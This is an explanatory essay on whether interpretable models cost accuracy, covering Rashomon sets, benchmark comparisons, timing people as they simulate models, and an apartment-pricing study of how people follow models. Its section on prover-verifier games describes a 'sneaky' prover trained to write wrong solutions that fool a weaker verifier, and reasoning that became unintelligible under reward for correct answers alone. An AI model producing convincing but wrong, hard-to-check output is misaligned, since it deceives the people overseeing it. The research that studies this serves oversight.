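The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that simplicity and accuracy usually conflict, a problem he called the Occam dilemma. "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods," he wrote. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction.

Other researchers have taken the same view. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) cites a 2015 paper on hospital patients by Caruana and colleagues, who wrote that "a tradeoff must be made between accuracy and intelligibility". It also reproduces a chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which the most accurate types of model are the hardest to explain.

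Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman's claim is generally untrue. She argues that on most problems with tabular data (rows and columns, like the bank's loan records) and noisy outcomes, very sparse models predict about as well as black boxes, which are models too complicated for people to follow. Loan outcomes are noisy because one applicant can repay while another with an identical file defaults.

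Rudin thinks Breiman saw a trade-off because the simple models he was thinking of were linear models and trees built by CART, his own tree-building program. CART chooses splits greedily, so it can miss a better small tree. Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, which includes optimized trees and generalized additive models. These can be much more accurate than a linear model. For example, in a linear model each year of age changes a person's predicted risk of reoffending by the same amount, while in an additive model the risk can fall with age and then level off.

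Rudin also describes a 2007 project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York. The data included dispatchers' typed notes and records of underground cables dating to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But the power company's engineers could comment on the logistic regressions, and their comments helped her team correct the data and refine the problem. She says this made the project more accurate overall, a benefit that wouldn't show up in a comparison of methods on a fixed dataset.

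The two positions conflict less than they seem to. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), the trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable, so choosing an interpretable model means losing some accuracy. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate in image recognition and language, where she says outcomes aren't noisy, since a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. The remaining dispute is over how often a noisy tabular problem has no accurate model that people can follow.

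### Why a large set of accurate models may contain simple ones

Rudin's argument relies on the Rashomon set of nearly equally accurate models. The name comes from a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as

```
Rashomon set   = all models with training error ≤ lowest training error + tolerance
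Rashomon ratio = size of the Rashomon set / size of the whole set of models
```

Suppose the bank's best tree is wrong on 17% of the training loans and the tolerance is 2 percentage points. The Rashomon set then contains every tree that is wrong on at most 19%. If the set is large, the bank may be able to choose a small tree from it.

Semenova and colleagues first make this precise with a counting argument. Suppose there are 100,000 possible models, 1% of them accurate, and the simple models are scattered among them at random. If 526 models are simple, the chance that none of them is accurate is about 0.99^526, or 0.5%. The researchers calculate how many simple models are enough for their full guarantee to hold with 99% probability:

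| Share of the 100,000 models that are accurate | Simple models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,156 |
| 1% | 526 |
| 5% | 104 |

The best simple model's training error is guaranteed to be close to the lowest error that any of the 100,000 models could achieve on new cases. The gap is at most the tolerance plus an amount that shrinks as the training data grows.

Simple models aren't really scattered at random, and Semenova and colleagues call this example artificial. If repayment depends on a particular combination of six features, all trees with two questions could be inaccurate. Another of their theorems therefore assumes instead that every accurate complex model has a simple model close to it, meaning one that gives nearly the same outputs, and that similar models have similar errors. You can picture the Rashomon set as a region filled with balls that don't overlap. Each ball contains at least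 one simple model, so a region that fits more balls contains more simple models.

The argument depends largely on the assumption about closeness. If every accurate complex model has a simple near-copy, so does the most accurate one, and its near-copy can't be much less accurate. The size of the set then mainly affects how many simple models the bank can choose from. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify for the methods and datasets people use in practice.

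According to Rudin, noisy problems have large Rashomon sets because noise leads developers to use simpler models. Complex models overfit the noise and do worse on new cases, so developers restrict themselves to less complex ones, a larger share of which perform about equally well.

To see whether real datasets fit the theory, Semenova and colleagues trained logistic regression models, CART trees, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines on 38 public classification datasets. Random forests and boosted trees combine many trees, so people can't follow them as they would a single tree. The researchers estimated each dataset's Rashomon ratio by sampling trees with seven levels of questions.

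On the datasets with the largest ratios, the five methods performed within about 5% of one another, and they did about as well on new cases as on the training data. Even the largest ratios were only around 10^−37 percent, because there are so many possible seven-level trees. The researchers found no dataset with a large ratio on which the methods differed much. On datasets with small ratios, the results varied, though the methods still performed alike on some of them.

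The bank can therefore run an easy check by training a logistic regression, a small tree, a random forest and boosted trees on its loans. If all four are about equally accurate, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a simpler accurate tree is more likely to succeed. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes a competition dataset for which some models were both interpretable and accurate, although the organizers had thought this was impossible.

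However, Semenova and colleagues set the tolerance at 5 percentage points, which would mean up to 500 more wrong decisions in 10,000 loan applications. A bank that will accept a loss of at most one point would have a much smaller Rashomon set, perhaps with no simple model in it.

### When a restriction costs accuracy

Dziugaite and colleagues approach the question without defining interpretability. They assume only that someone has marked some of the available models as interpretable and that the developer must choose among those. They then split a model's error on new cases into two parts:

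```
error on new cases = approximation error + estimation error
```

The approximation error is the error of the best model in the set. The estimation error is the extra error that arises because the developer, with limited data, may pick a worse one.

Restricting the set can't reduce the approximation error, because the best interpretable model was already available in the full set. It can reduce the estimation error, since a smaller set has fewer models that fit the training data by luck. A standard result puts an upper limit on the estimation error that is roughly proportional to

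```
√(capacity of the set / number of training cases)
```

One measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that models in the set could classify correctly whatever labels the cases had.

An invented example shows what can happen. Suppose the best possible model for the bank's loans has an error of 15%, and the best interpretable one has 17%. The full set has 25 times the capacity of the interpretable set, so its estimation error is five times as large. If estimation errors follow the formula exactly, the totals are:

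| Past loans for training | Full set | Interpretable models only |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15 + 8.0 = 23.0% | 17 + 1.6 = 18.6% |
| 5,000 | 15 + 2.5 = 17.5% | 17 + 0.5 = 17.5% |
| 50,000 | 15 + 0.8 = 15.8% | 17 + 0.2 = 17.2% |

With 500 loans, the restriction improves accuracy by 4.4 points. With 5,000 it makes no difference, and with 50,000 it lowers accuracy by 1.4 points. Real errors won't follow the formula exactly, because it gives only an upper limit. But the example shows how researchers can find that simple models are less accurate, equally accurate or more accurate without contradicting one another. It also suggests that a bank with a small dataset would lose less accuracy by choosing a simple model than one with millions of records.

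Problems without noise can be less favourable to simple models. When the full set contains a nearly perfect model, the set's estimation error can shrink in proportion to capacity divided by the number of training cases, rather than the square root of that ratio. For example, with 10,000 training cases and ignoring constants, a full set with a capacity of 100 has a limit on estimation error of 100/10,000, or 1%. An interpretable set with a capacity of 4 but no nearly perfect model has a limit of √(4/10,000), or 2%. The interpretable set then has both a higher limit on estimation error and a higher approximation error. This fits Rudin's exception for images and language.

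A restriction can also make an accurate model harder to find. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with rules made of three groups of conditions, such as this invented one:

```
refuse if (high balance AND recent missed payment)
       OR (low income AND large loan)
       OR (new customer AND no savings)
```

The same rule can be written as eight conditions that must all hold, starting with "high balance OR low income OR new customer". Both versions refuse the same applicants, but the shorter one is probably quicker to check.

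Finding an accurate rule in the short form takes an impractical amount of computing as the number of features grows, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is wrong. Finding one in the long form is feasible, even though the program has to consider far more possible conditions (64,000 with 20 yes/no features). So an equally accurate short rule could exist that the bank can't find.

### What recent benchmarks measured

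Billa and colleagues provide the broadest recent comparison of interpretable models. It covers 137 regression datasets, where the model predicts a number, and 79 classification datasets with two categories. They restricted the settings to keep the models small. For example, they limited trees to six levels because deeper trees often had hundreds or thousands of nodes.

On the regression datasets, the methods had a clear order. Explainable boosting machines, or EBMs, did best. An EBM is a generalized additive model that learns its curves by boosting, and it can also include terms for pairs of features. Programs that search for short formulas came next, though the difference between their scores and those of EBMs wasn't statistically significant. Ordinary linear models were near the bottom. The ranking depended on the data in several ways:

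- When the outcome didn't follow straight lines, linear models did badly, while formulas, additive models and trees coped well.
- When one feature was strongly related to the outcome, all the methods performed similarly.
- Short formulas did especially well on small datasets but lost ground on large ones.

The last result fits the theory. Billa and colleagues found that the formulas stayed very short even with plenty of data, and giving the program more time didn't help. They suggest that its strict preference for short formulas kept it from capturing finer patterns. In Dziugaite and colleagues' terms, the restriction reduced accuracy more once there was enough data to learn a more complicated model.

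The bank's choice between approving and refusing a loan is a classification problem, and the results for classification were much less orderly. EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did poorly, but the other models' results overlapped. Billa and colleagues split the datasets by size, number of features and other properties, and still found no stable ranking. The choice of model still matters, because the best and worst models on a dataset often differed noticeably, but the best model changed from one dataset to the next. The bank would have to train several kinds of model to find out which suits its loans.

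The benchmark also compared simpler and more complicated models of the same kind. GOSDT, a program that searches for the best small tree, produced trees with far fewer nodes than the usual greedy method, but the greedy trees predicted slightly better overall. GOSDT took about 100 times as long to train, but the bank would train the model only once, and its officers would save time on every file they checked. Among linear models, adding squares and products of features improved the predictions but greatly increased the number of terms.

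Some methods were also less robust when the researchers changed the mix of outcomes between training and testing. In regression tasks, trees and the linear models with added terms fell in the rankings, while linear models that drop weak features tended to be more robust. A model's lead in accuracy may therefore not last for a lender whose customers change over time.

Billa and colleagues didn't include random forests, neural networks or other black boxes, so their benchmark can't show how much accuracy a developer gives up by choosing an interpretable model. They cite a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off, but say it focused on generalized additive models and left out other relevant interpretable methods.

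The experiment by Singh and colleagues with coding agents included a strong black box, TabPFN, and its results support both positions. Linear regression and a small tree ranked far behind TabPFN, but HingeEBM, which the agents designed, nearly matched its rank. But ranks don't show how large the differences in error were, so a model can rank last on every dataset and still be only slightly less accurate than the winner.

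Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) say in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that the trade-off is avoidable even in language models. They call it "an artefact of model design" and report that their interpretable language models perform as well as comparable opaque ones. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) makes a similar claim about image recognition, where neural networks that compare an image with stored examples were as accurate as unrestricted ones.

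For Barbiero and colleagues, though, an "interpretable" model must use concepts as its users understand them, base its output only on those concepts, and combine them in ways users can manage. A person might be able to follow the step from concepts to output in such a model, but working out the concepts from the raw text or pixels by hand would be much harder. The result is therefore evidence that this kind of interpretability needn't reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show that people could simulate the whole model.

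### Simple to describe, slow to simulate

The same problem affects the evidence on tabular data. Semenova and colleagues define a simple model as one from a smaller or less flexible set of models, and they treat logistic regression and CART as their simple methods. Yet by the estimate given earlier, about twice as many people could simulate Slack and colleagues' tree as their logistic regression. Models that both count as simple in the statistical theory can therefore differ greatly in how easily people simulate them.

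EBMs did best in the benchmark, and each of their curves is easy to read. But to simulate an EBM with 15 features, a person has to read 15 values off 15 charts and add them up, along with a value for any pair of features the model includes. A tree with 15 questions might need only three or four comparisons. Extra curves also slowed readers in the COGAM study.

Rudin's index card is also a loose limit for this purpose. A tree with 15 nodes and a scorecard with ten additions could both fit on one, but an officer might need several times as long to work through the scorecard. The bank can't choose between them using a benchmark on which they are equally accurate.

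Neither Semenova and colleagues nor Billa and colleagues timed anyone. The 2018 study by Lage and colleagues timed people, but only on trees that had already passed an accuracy threshold, so it didn't measure how much accuracy is lost for each second saved. To measure that, a researcher would need to train several kinds of model on the same data, test their accuracy on new cases, and time the same people simulating each model.

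### Pricing seconds against errors

Once the bank has both measurements, it can compare them. Suppose model A is 83% accurate and takes an officer 40 seconds to simulate, while model B is 80% accurate and takes 15 seconds. Officers simulate the model by hand for 10,000 applications and follow its output each time.

```
time saved by B   = 10,000 × (40 − 15) s    = 250,000 s ≈ 69 hours
extra errors by B = 10,000 × (0.83 − 0.80)  = 300
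break-even cost   = 250,000 s / 300 errors  ≈ 833 s ≈ 14 minutes per error
```

Model B is the better choice only if each error creates less than about 14 minutes of work for the bank, or about $9 at an invented staff cost of $40 an hour. A bad loan usually costs far more, so a lender should normally choose A. But if the models only decide which department handles an application, and a colleague can fix a mistake in five minutes, the 300 extra errors take 25 hours to fix and B still saves the bank 44 hours.

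The break-even point doesn't depend on the number of applications, as long as officers check all of them. If they check only one in ten and the model decides the rest automatically, B saves about 7 hours but still makes 300 more errors overall, so the break-even point falls to about 83 seconds per error. Easy simulation therefore justifies a smaller loss of accuracy when people rarely simulate the model.

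The bank should also allow for uncertainty in the accuracy figures. Suppose it tested both models on 1,000 past loans. A alone was right on 60 of them and B alone on 30, which gives the 3-point difference. The 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 1.85 points, so the true difference could plausibly be from 1.15 to 4.85 points. The break-even time lost per error could then be from about 9 to 36 minutes, even if the response times were exact. If each error loses the bank 20 minutes, it needs more test cases before it can choose with confidence.

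Before choosing, the bank could also look for a model between the two. Suppose it searches the Rashomon set and finds model C, which is 82% accurate and takes 20 seconds to simulate.

| Change | Extra time per application | Accuracy gained | Break-even cost per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From B to C | 5 s | 2 points | about 4 minutes |
| From C to A | 20 s | 1 point | about 33 minutes |

C is now the best choice whenever the bank loses between about 4 and 33 minutes per error. Without C, a bank that loses 20 minutes per error would have chosen A over B. Choosing C instead of A saves it 56 hours of checking but adds 100 errors, which lose it 33 hours, for a net saving of about 22 hours.

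## Models too large to simulate whole

An officer could work by hand through any of the bank's models in that calculation, but many accurate models are far too large. The biggest neural networks that Lage and colleagues trained had three layers of 100 units, so each prediction requires more than 20,000 multiplications. At ten seconds each, a person would need over 55 hours to make one prediction.

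Researchers can still time people as they simulate a small imitation of such a model, ask them to predict the large model's behaviour from its explanations, or have them check its answers, but none of these is the same as simulating the large model itself.

### Timing people on a local surrogate

Lage and colleagues trained 250 networks on their fourth dataset, Covertype, where the model predicts which type of tree covers a piece of land. Logistic regression reached 71% accuracy, so they set the threshold at 75% to justify the networks' complexity.

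In place of the whole network, participants would see a local surrogate, a small readable model that imitates the large one near a single input. Lage and colleagues adapted the idea from a 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues. Their recipe for one input is:

1. Find the 20 most similar cases in the data and generate 10,000 artificial cases close to the input, using the spread of those 20 as a guide.
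2. Run the network on all 10,000 and mark whether each gets the same answer as the original input.
3. If more than 75% fall into one group, fit no tree and treat the input as far from any decision boundary, meaning a place where a small change flips the answer.
4. Otherwise, drop cases from the larger group until the groups are equal, and hold back 20% of the cases for testing.
5. Fit trees of increasing depth, up to ten levels, and keep the first that classifies at least 90% of the held-back cases correctly.

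Suppose the bank's network refuses an applicant whose balance is 60% of her limit. The recipe generates 10,000 similar applicants, and the resulting tree might show that the network refuses those with balances above 57% of their limits and approves the rest. An officer would use this tree and the original applicant's details to work out the decision, and would be timed as before.

Step 4 keeps the 90% requirement from being too easy. If 70% of the invented applicants got the same answer as she did, a tree that always answered "same" would be right 70% of the time. With equal groups, that tree would be right only half the time, so to pass, a tree has to find where the network's answer changes.

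### Scoring well by having few boundaries

An input far from a boundary has no tree to time. Lage and colleagues count its response time as zero, which gives it the highest possible score, the cap itself. The network's score is then

```
score(M) = share of inputs near a boundary × average HIS for those inputs
         + share of inputs away from boundaries × cap
```

A program can compute both shares without any participants, so people only need to work on inputs near a boundary. That saves a lot of their time, but it also means that a network can score well mainly because few inputs lie near its boundaries. Here are two invented networks with a cap of 60 seconds:

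| | Inputs near a boundary | Mean time on their trees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 10% | 50 s | 0.10 × 10 + 0.90 × 60 = 55 |
| Network B | 50% | 20 s | 0.50 × 40 + 0.50 × 60 = 50 |

Network A beats Network B, although people take two and a half times as long on A's trees. Even if nobody could finish one of A's trees within the cap, A would score 54 and still beat B.

This makes some sense, because if the network refuses an applicant and nearly everyone like her, an officer has little to work out about her case. But the officer would need a program to identify such applicants. If the officer mostly handles borderline files, the bank should compare only the scores near the boundary, which are 10 for A and 40 for B.

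Under the 75% rule, the formula would count a real applicant's case as taking no time even if 24% of the invented applicants closest to her got a different answer. Lage and colleagues tried nine combinations of settings for the size and shape of the region around each input, and mostly the same networks came out best by each proxy. They don't report a similar test for the 75% rule.

Some inputs near a boundary may have no tree of ten levels or fewer that reaches 90%. Lage and colleagues assume that people couldn't interpret a deeper tree, but they don't say what score these inputs should get. A researcher should give them zero, because treating them like the other inputs without a tree would give the maximum score to the most complicated parts of the network.

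The local method also weakens the comparison between models. In the decision tree runs, participants answered questions about the same inputs for every tree. Each network has boundaries in different places, so participants would get different inputs for each one, and a network might seem faster to simulate because the inputs near its boundaries happened to be easier.

### A readable surrogate on an opaque model

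Two of the NeurIPS reviewers doubted that a surrogate's readability reflects the network's. One called this the least convincing part of the paper by Lage and colleagues, because a model that is easy to explain near each input can still be opaque as a whole. Suppose the bank's network has a two-question tree for every applicant, but the questions and limits change from one applicant to the next. Officers would work through each tree quickly, but after a hundred files they still couldn't predict the network's decision on the next one.

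The other reviewer suggested searching over combinations of networks and explanation methods, since a method that works well for one network might work poorly for another. This would at least make clear that a fast response time depends on both. The measured time would apply only while the bank kept using the same kind of surrogate.

The first reviewer also asked why the surrogate had to describe only changes in the final answer. It could instead describe changes in the network's confidence, for example that a higher balance makes approval less likely. People would then have something to work out for inputs far from a boundary, and the formula would no longer need to give all those inputs the maximum.

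Lage and colleagues did not test these scores with people in their 2018 study, whose participants worked only with decision trees. For the networks, they report only simulations that used a proxy for response time, such as the surrogate's path length.

### Predicting a language model from its own explanation

Language models are far larger than these networks, but they can generate written explanations of their answers. If a model's explanation for refusing a loan is that the balance is too high, an officer might use it to predict the model's answer for another applicant. The explanation could help even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer.

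Hong and Roth tested this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, published in January 2026. They used yes/no questions that require some unstated reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Participants saw a question, the answer a "robot" (GPT-4) gave, and a follow-up question. They had to predict the robot's answer to the follow-up, even if they thought it was wrong. In the second phase, they also saw the robot's explanation of its first answer.

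The study had 28 volunteers and 50 starting questions, each with seven follow-ups. Language models devised three of the seven. The other four made controlled changes to the starting question, such as replacing "all" with "some" or a car with a sports car. GPT-4 wrote one of these four, which reversed an assumption in the starting question.

| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
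|---|---|---|
| Devised by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Devised by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Devised by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| An assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Supporting facts added | 76% | 82% |
| A key word replaced | 76% | 80% |
| A quantity word changed | 82% | 84% |
| All follow-ups | 61.4% | 63.4% |

There were 100 questions of each type, so the explanations led to about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, a gain that could easily be chance. Participants' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. For people, the data fit Hong and Roth's description of the gains as modest and uneven better than the claim in their abstract that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy".

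The participants' written reasons help explain the pattern. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question, but not when the follow-up changed a condition they never mentioned. Sometimes they misled people. One participant read that the robot had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that it would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this case to illustrate how a persuasive detail can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

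Two language models also took the test as judges, and explanations helped them far more than people, raising the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger one's by about 15. These averages include explanations from two models besides GPT-4, so they aren't directly comparable with the human result. The judges could also decline to predict, while people always had to guess. If declining counted as a wrong answer, some of the gain may come from judges answering more often once they had an explanation.

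Explanations also made the judges less likely to repeat the robot's first answer. When GPT-4 had got the first question wrong, the judges repeated its answer 20 to 30 percentage points less often on follow-ups devised by language models. But the judges are a poor substitute for people on this task, because their predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

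Hong and Roth measured predictions, confidence and written reasons, but they don't report response times. Explanations take time to read, so they would usually lower a score based only on response time, even if they helped people predict correctly. A researcher would need to report the accuracy of people's predictions along with their response times, and decide whether those times include writing the reasons.

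### Checking is not simulating

People often already have a language model's answer and need to decide whether to believe it, so they don't need to predict it. Researchers use "legibility" to mean how easily a reader can follow and check the model's reasoning.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes a word problem that illustrates how checking a solution differs from simulating the model. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The father is 45, but in one solution the model multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36. Someone checking that solution should reject it, while someone simulating the model should predict that it will answer 36.

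Checking also differs from verification in the earlier experiments because people's answers are scored against the truth rather than the model's own output. A person can check one solution quickly and correctly without being able to predict what the model will write for the next problem.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, make a related distinction between explanations and legible solutions. An explanation describes how a model reasoned, whether or not its answer was right, while a legible solution lets a reader judge whether the answer is right, regardless of how the model found it. They add that a model can have either property without the other.

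### Training for correct answers alone

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, first trained a language model on grade-school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer because it solved each question in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible but still ended in the right answer.

The researchers then gave 75 paid contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The contractors couldn't use scratch paper or a calculator, and those who ran out of time had to guess. They got no feedback on their judgements and worked for at most four hours, which limited learning and tiredness. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements.

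People checked the trained model's solutions less accurately and more slowly than those it wrote before this training. According to OpenAI's summary, they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions. Accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

The 45-second limit turns slow answers into errors, as do the simulation time limits described earlier. Kirchner and colleagues also report the average time people took to label solutions correctly, but that average can't show how long the hardest solutions would have taken without a limit. If a muddled solution took three minutes to read carefully, most of its labels would be guesses.

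Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, so a contractor who called every solution wrong would have scored about 50%. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) did not have this balance. It tested people on only ten solutions to avoid tiring them, and nine were wrong, so someone who rejected every solution would have scored 90%.

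### Training a model against a weak checker

Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other to make solutions easier to check. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how convincing they are. The verifier was typically trained with about a thousandth of the computation used for the prover. Ideally, the verifier would accept every correct solution from the prover and reject every incorrect one, even from a prover trying to fool it.

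Each round of training has two phases. The verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds. The prover then learns to write convincing solutions in one of two roles, which the researchers assign at random. In the "helpful" role its answers should be correct, and in the "sneaky" role they should be wrong. For each problem, the training program subtracts the average verifier score from every solution's score and gives these rewards:

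| Adjusted verifier score | Helpful, correct | Helpful, wrong | Sneaky, correct | Sneaky, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| 0 or below | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Tricks that fool the verifier in one round become training examples for the next, so the sneaky prover has to keep finding new ones. Training became unstable when the verifier was a tenth of its usual size, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool.

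As training went on, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as before training, and considerably more of them were right. People benefited even though the training used a small model's judgements and no human ones. This result comes from one set of fairly easy maths problems, though.

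The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. Kirchner and colleagues say in their abstract that people became worse at judging these solutions as training progressed, but this comes from a pilot with ten contractors that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. The contractors had one minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, so learning or tiredness could have affected the trend.

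### The price of a checkable answer

The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained for correctness alone.

Whether the tax is worth paying depends on how many more errors people catch. Suppose people catch half the errors of the 80% model and four-fifths of those of the 60% model, and never reject a correct answer. These catch rates are invented, but they show the trade-off for 100 answers:

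| | Correct | Wrong and caught | Wrong and missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for correctness alone | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Trained to be checkable | 60 | 32 | 8 |

With the checkable model, people accept two fewer wrong answers but have to redo 22 more answers. The share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 11% to 12%. A less accurate model would therefore have to be much easier to check to give people more reliable answers.

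Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the tax arose partly because the model had to solve the problem and convince the reader in the same text. They suggested letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to rewrite the solution. Kim and Lee tried this with a solver, trained only for correctness, and a "translator", trained to keep the solver's answer and make the reasoning checkable.

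On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, so translation lost almost no accuracy. A single prover trained in the ordinary way reached only 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that this prover couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap. They found the translated solutions shorter and more structured but didn't test them with people. The translator also can't correct the solver, so when the solver is wrong, a faithful translation is wrong too and is useful only if a reader notices the error.

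### Legible to models, legible to people

Much of the later work uses language models instead of people as readers. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave two small models progressively longer parts of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded how often they reached the correct answer. They used 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models answering maths, science and law-school logic questions.

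More accurate models tended to produce reasoning that helped the small models less, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of 12 for how much its reasoning helped. But Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helping the small models, so a model can do well on both. Shorter reasoning wasn't reliably better, since some of the most concise models skipped steps that the small models needed.

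The few studies with people mostly collected ratings. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), participants found the raw reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, harder to interpret and more mentally demanding than step-by-step solutions generated by an ordinary algorithm. Summaries of R1's reasoning fell in between. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) describes ratings of the same kinds of text on a five-point scale, including how predictable people found them. These ratings don't show whether anyone could predict the model's answer or how long the prediction would take.

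One of the newer tests, in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), comes closer to simulation. Language models read a maths solution that stops before the final answer and predict where the reasoning is heading. A reader who expects the solution to reach a wrong answer should predict that answer. Researchers could give people the same unfinished solutions and record their predictions and response times to measure how quickly people can follow the model's written reasoning to its answer.

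## Whether quick simulation leads to better decisions

The bank wants trees that its officers can simulate quickly because it expects them to make better loan decisions with a tree they can follow. They should rely on the tree when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Response times from a simulation test can't show whether they do, because the correct answer in the test is whatever the tree outputs, even when the tree is wrong.

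*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tests this expectation most directly. It reports four experiments with 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk. In two of them, the same people simulated a model and then made a judgement with its help. The researchers scored simulation by how close people came to the model's output, so the results apply only indirectly to quick simulation.

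### Pricing apartments with a visible or hidden model

Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. They saw eight features of each apartment, such as its size, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. Four groups also had help from a linear model, each with a different version. The model used either two features or all eight, and people saw either its weights or only its predictions. A fifth group had no model.

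The two-feature model was

```
price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000
```

The two-feature model predicted a price of $1,015,000 for an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet. The eight-feature model used the same weights for bathrooms and size, plus weights for six other features. The researchers chose typical apartments for which the two models made the same prediction to the nearest $100,000, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

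The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each group. They practised on ten apartments and saw the actual prices. For each of twelve new apartments, people with a model guessed its prediction, saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the sale price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and both models overpriced them because they added $350,000 for every bathroom. One of these, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the models priced it at $1.5 million.

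People simulated the visible two-feature model best. Judging from the published test statistics, their average simulation error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower than that of the other groups with a model, which is a large effect. The visible eight-feature model was the hardest to simulate, harder even than the hidden models, whose predictions people could only guess from the practice apartments.

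People who could simulate the model well didn't follow it more closely. On typical apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so copying it would have improved their estimates. Yet the estimates of people with the visible two-feature model differed from the model's predictions about as much as those of people with the hidden eight-feature model. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. People with any kind of model made better estimates than people without one.

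On the apartment with three bathrooms, seeing the weights made people worse at correcting the model's overestimate. Going by the published statistics, they moved about $37,000 less from it, on average, than people with hidden models did. The results for the other unusual apartment, which had two bathrooms, are harder to interpret. People who saw the weights made worse estimates of its price but didn't stay significantly closer to the model's prediction. That is odd, since moving away from an overestimate usually brings people closer to the real price.

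### Why people missed the mistakes

The next three experiments tested possible reasons, and all of them included the apartment with three bathrooms. The last column of the table, calculated from the published test statistics, shows how much less people moved away from the model's prediction when they could see its weights.

| Experiment | People | What changed | Difference, in standard deviations |
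|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical US prices | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | 0.01 |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | Two-feature models only, no simulation step | 0.37 |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | As above, plus a message about the unusual layout | 0.00 |

The differences in the third experiment and in the group with a warning were not statistically significant.

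Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate while their guess of the model's prediction was still on the screen. Those who had simulated the model correctly saw a figure of about $1.5 million. People with hidden models tended to guess lower, because they wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout. Simulating the model well may therefore have made people's final estimates worse.

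Anchoring on a simulated price can't be the full explanation, because nobody simulated the model in the fourth experiment and the difference was as large as before. The other suggested cause is information overload, where people busy reading the weights fail to notice that the apartment is unusual. The result with the warning fits this explanation, though the warning may not have solved the problem completely. With an even stranger apartment, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet, people who saw the weights still moved about 0.16 standard deviations less, a difference that could be due to chance.

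The third experiment used another measure of how much people follow a model, called weight of advice:

```
weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|
```

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which gives a weight of 0.5. People didn't follow the visible two-feature model more than the hidden eight-feature one on this measure either. They also gave about the same weight to predictions labelled as coming from a human expert.

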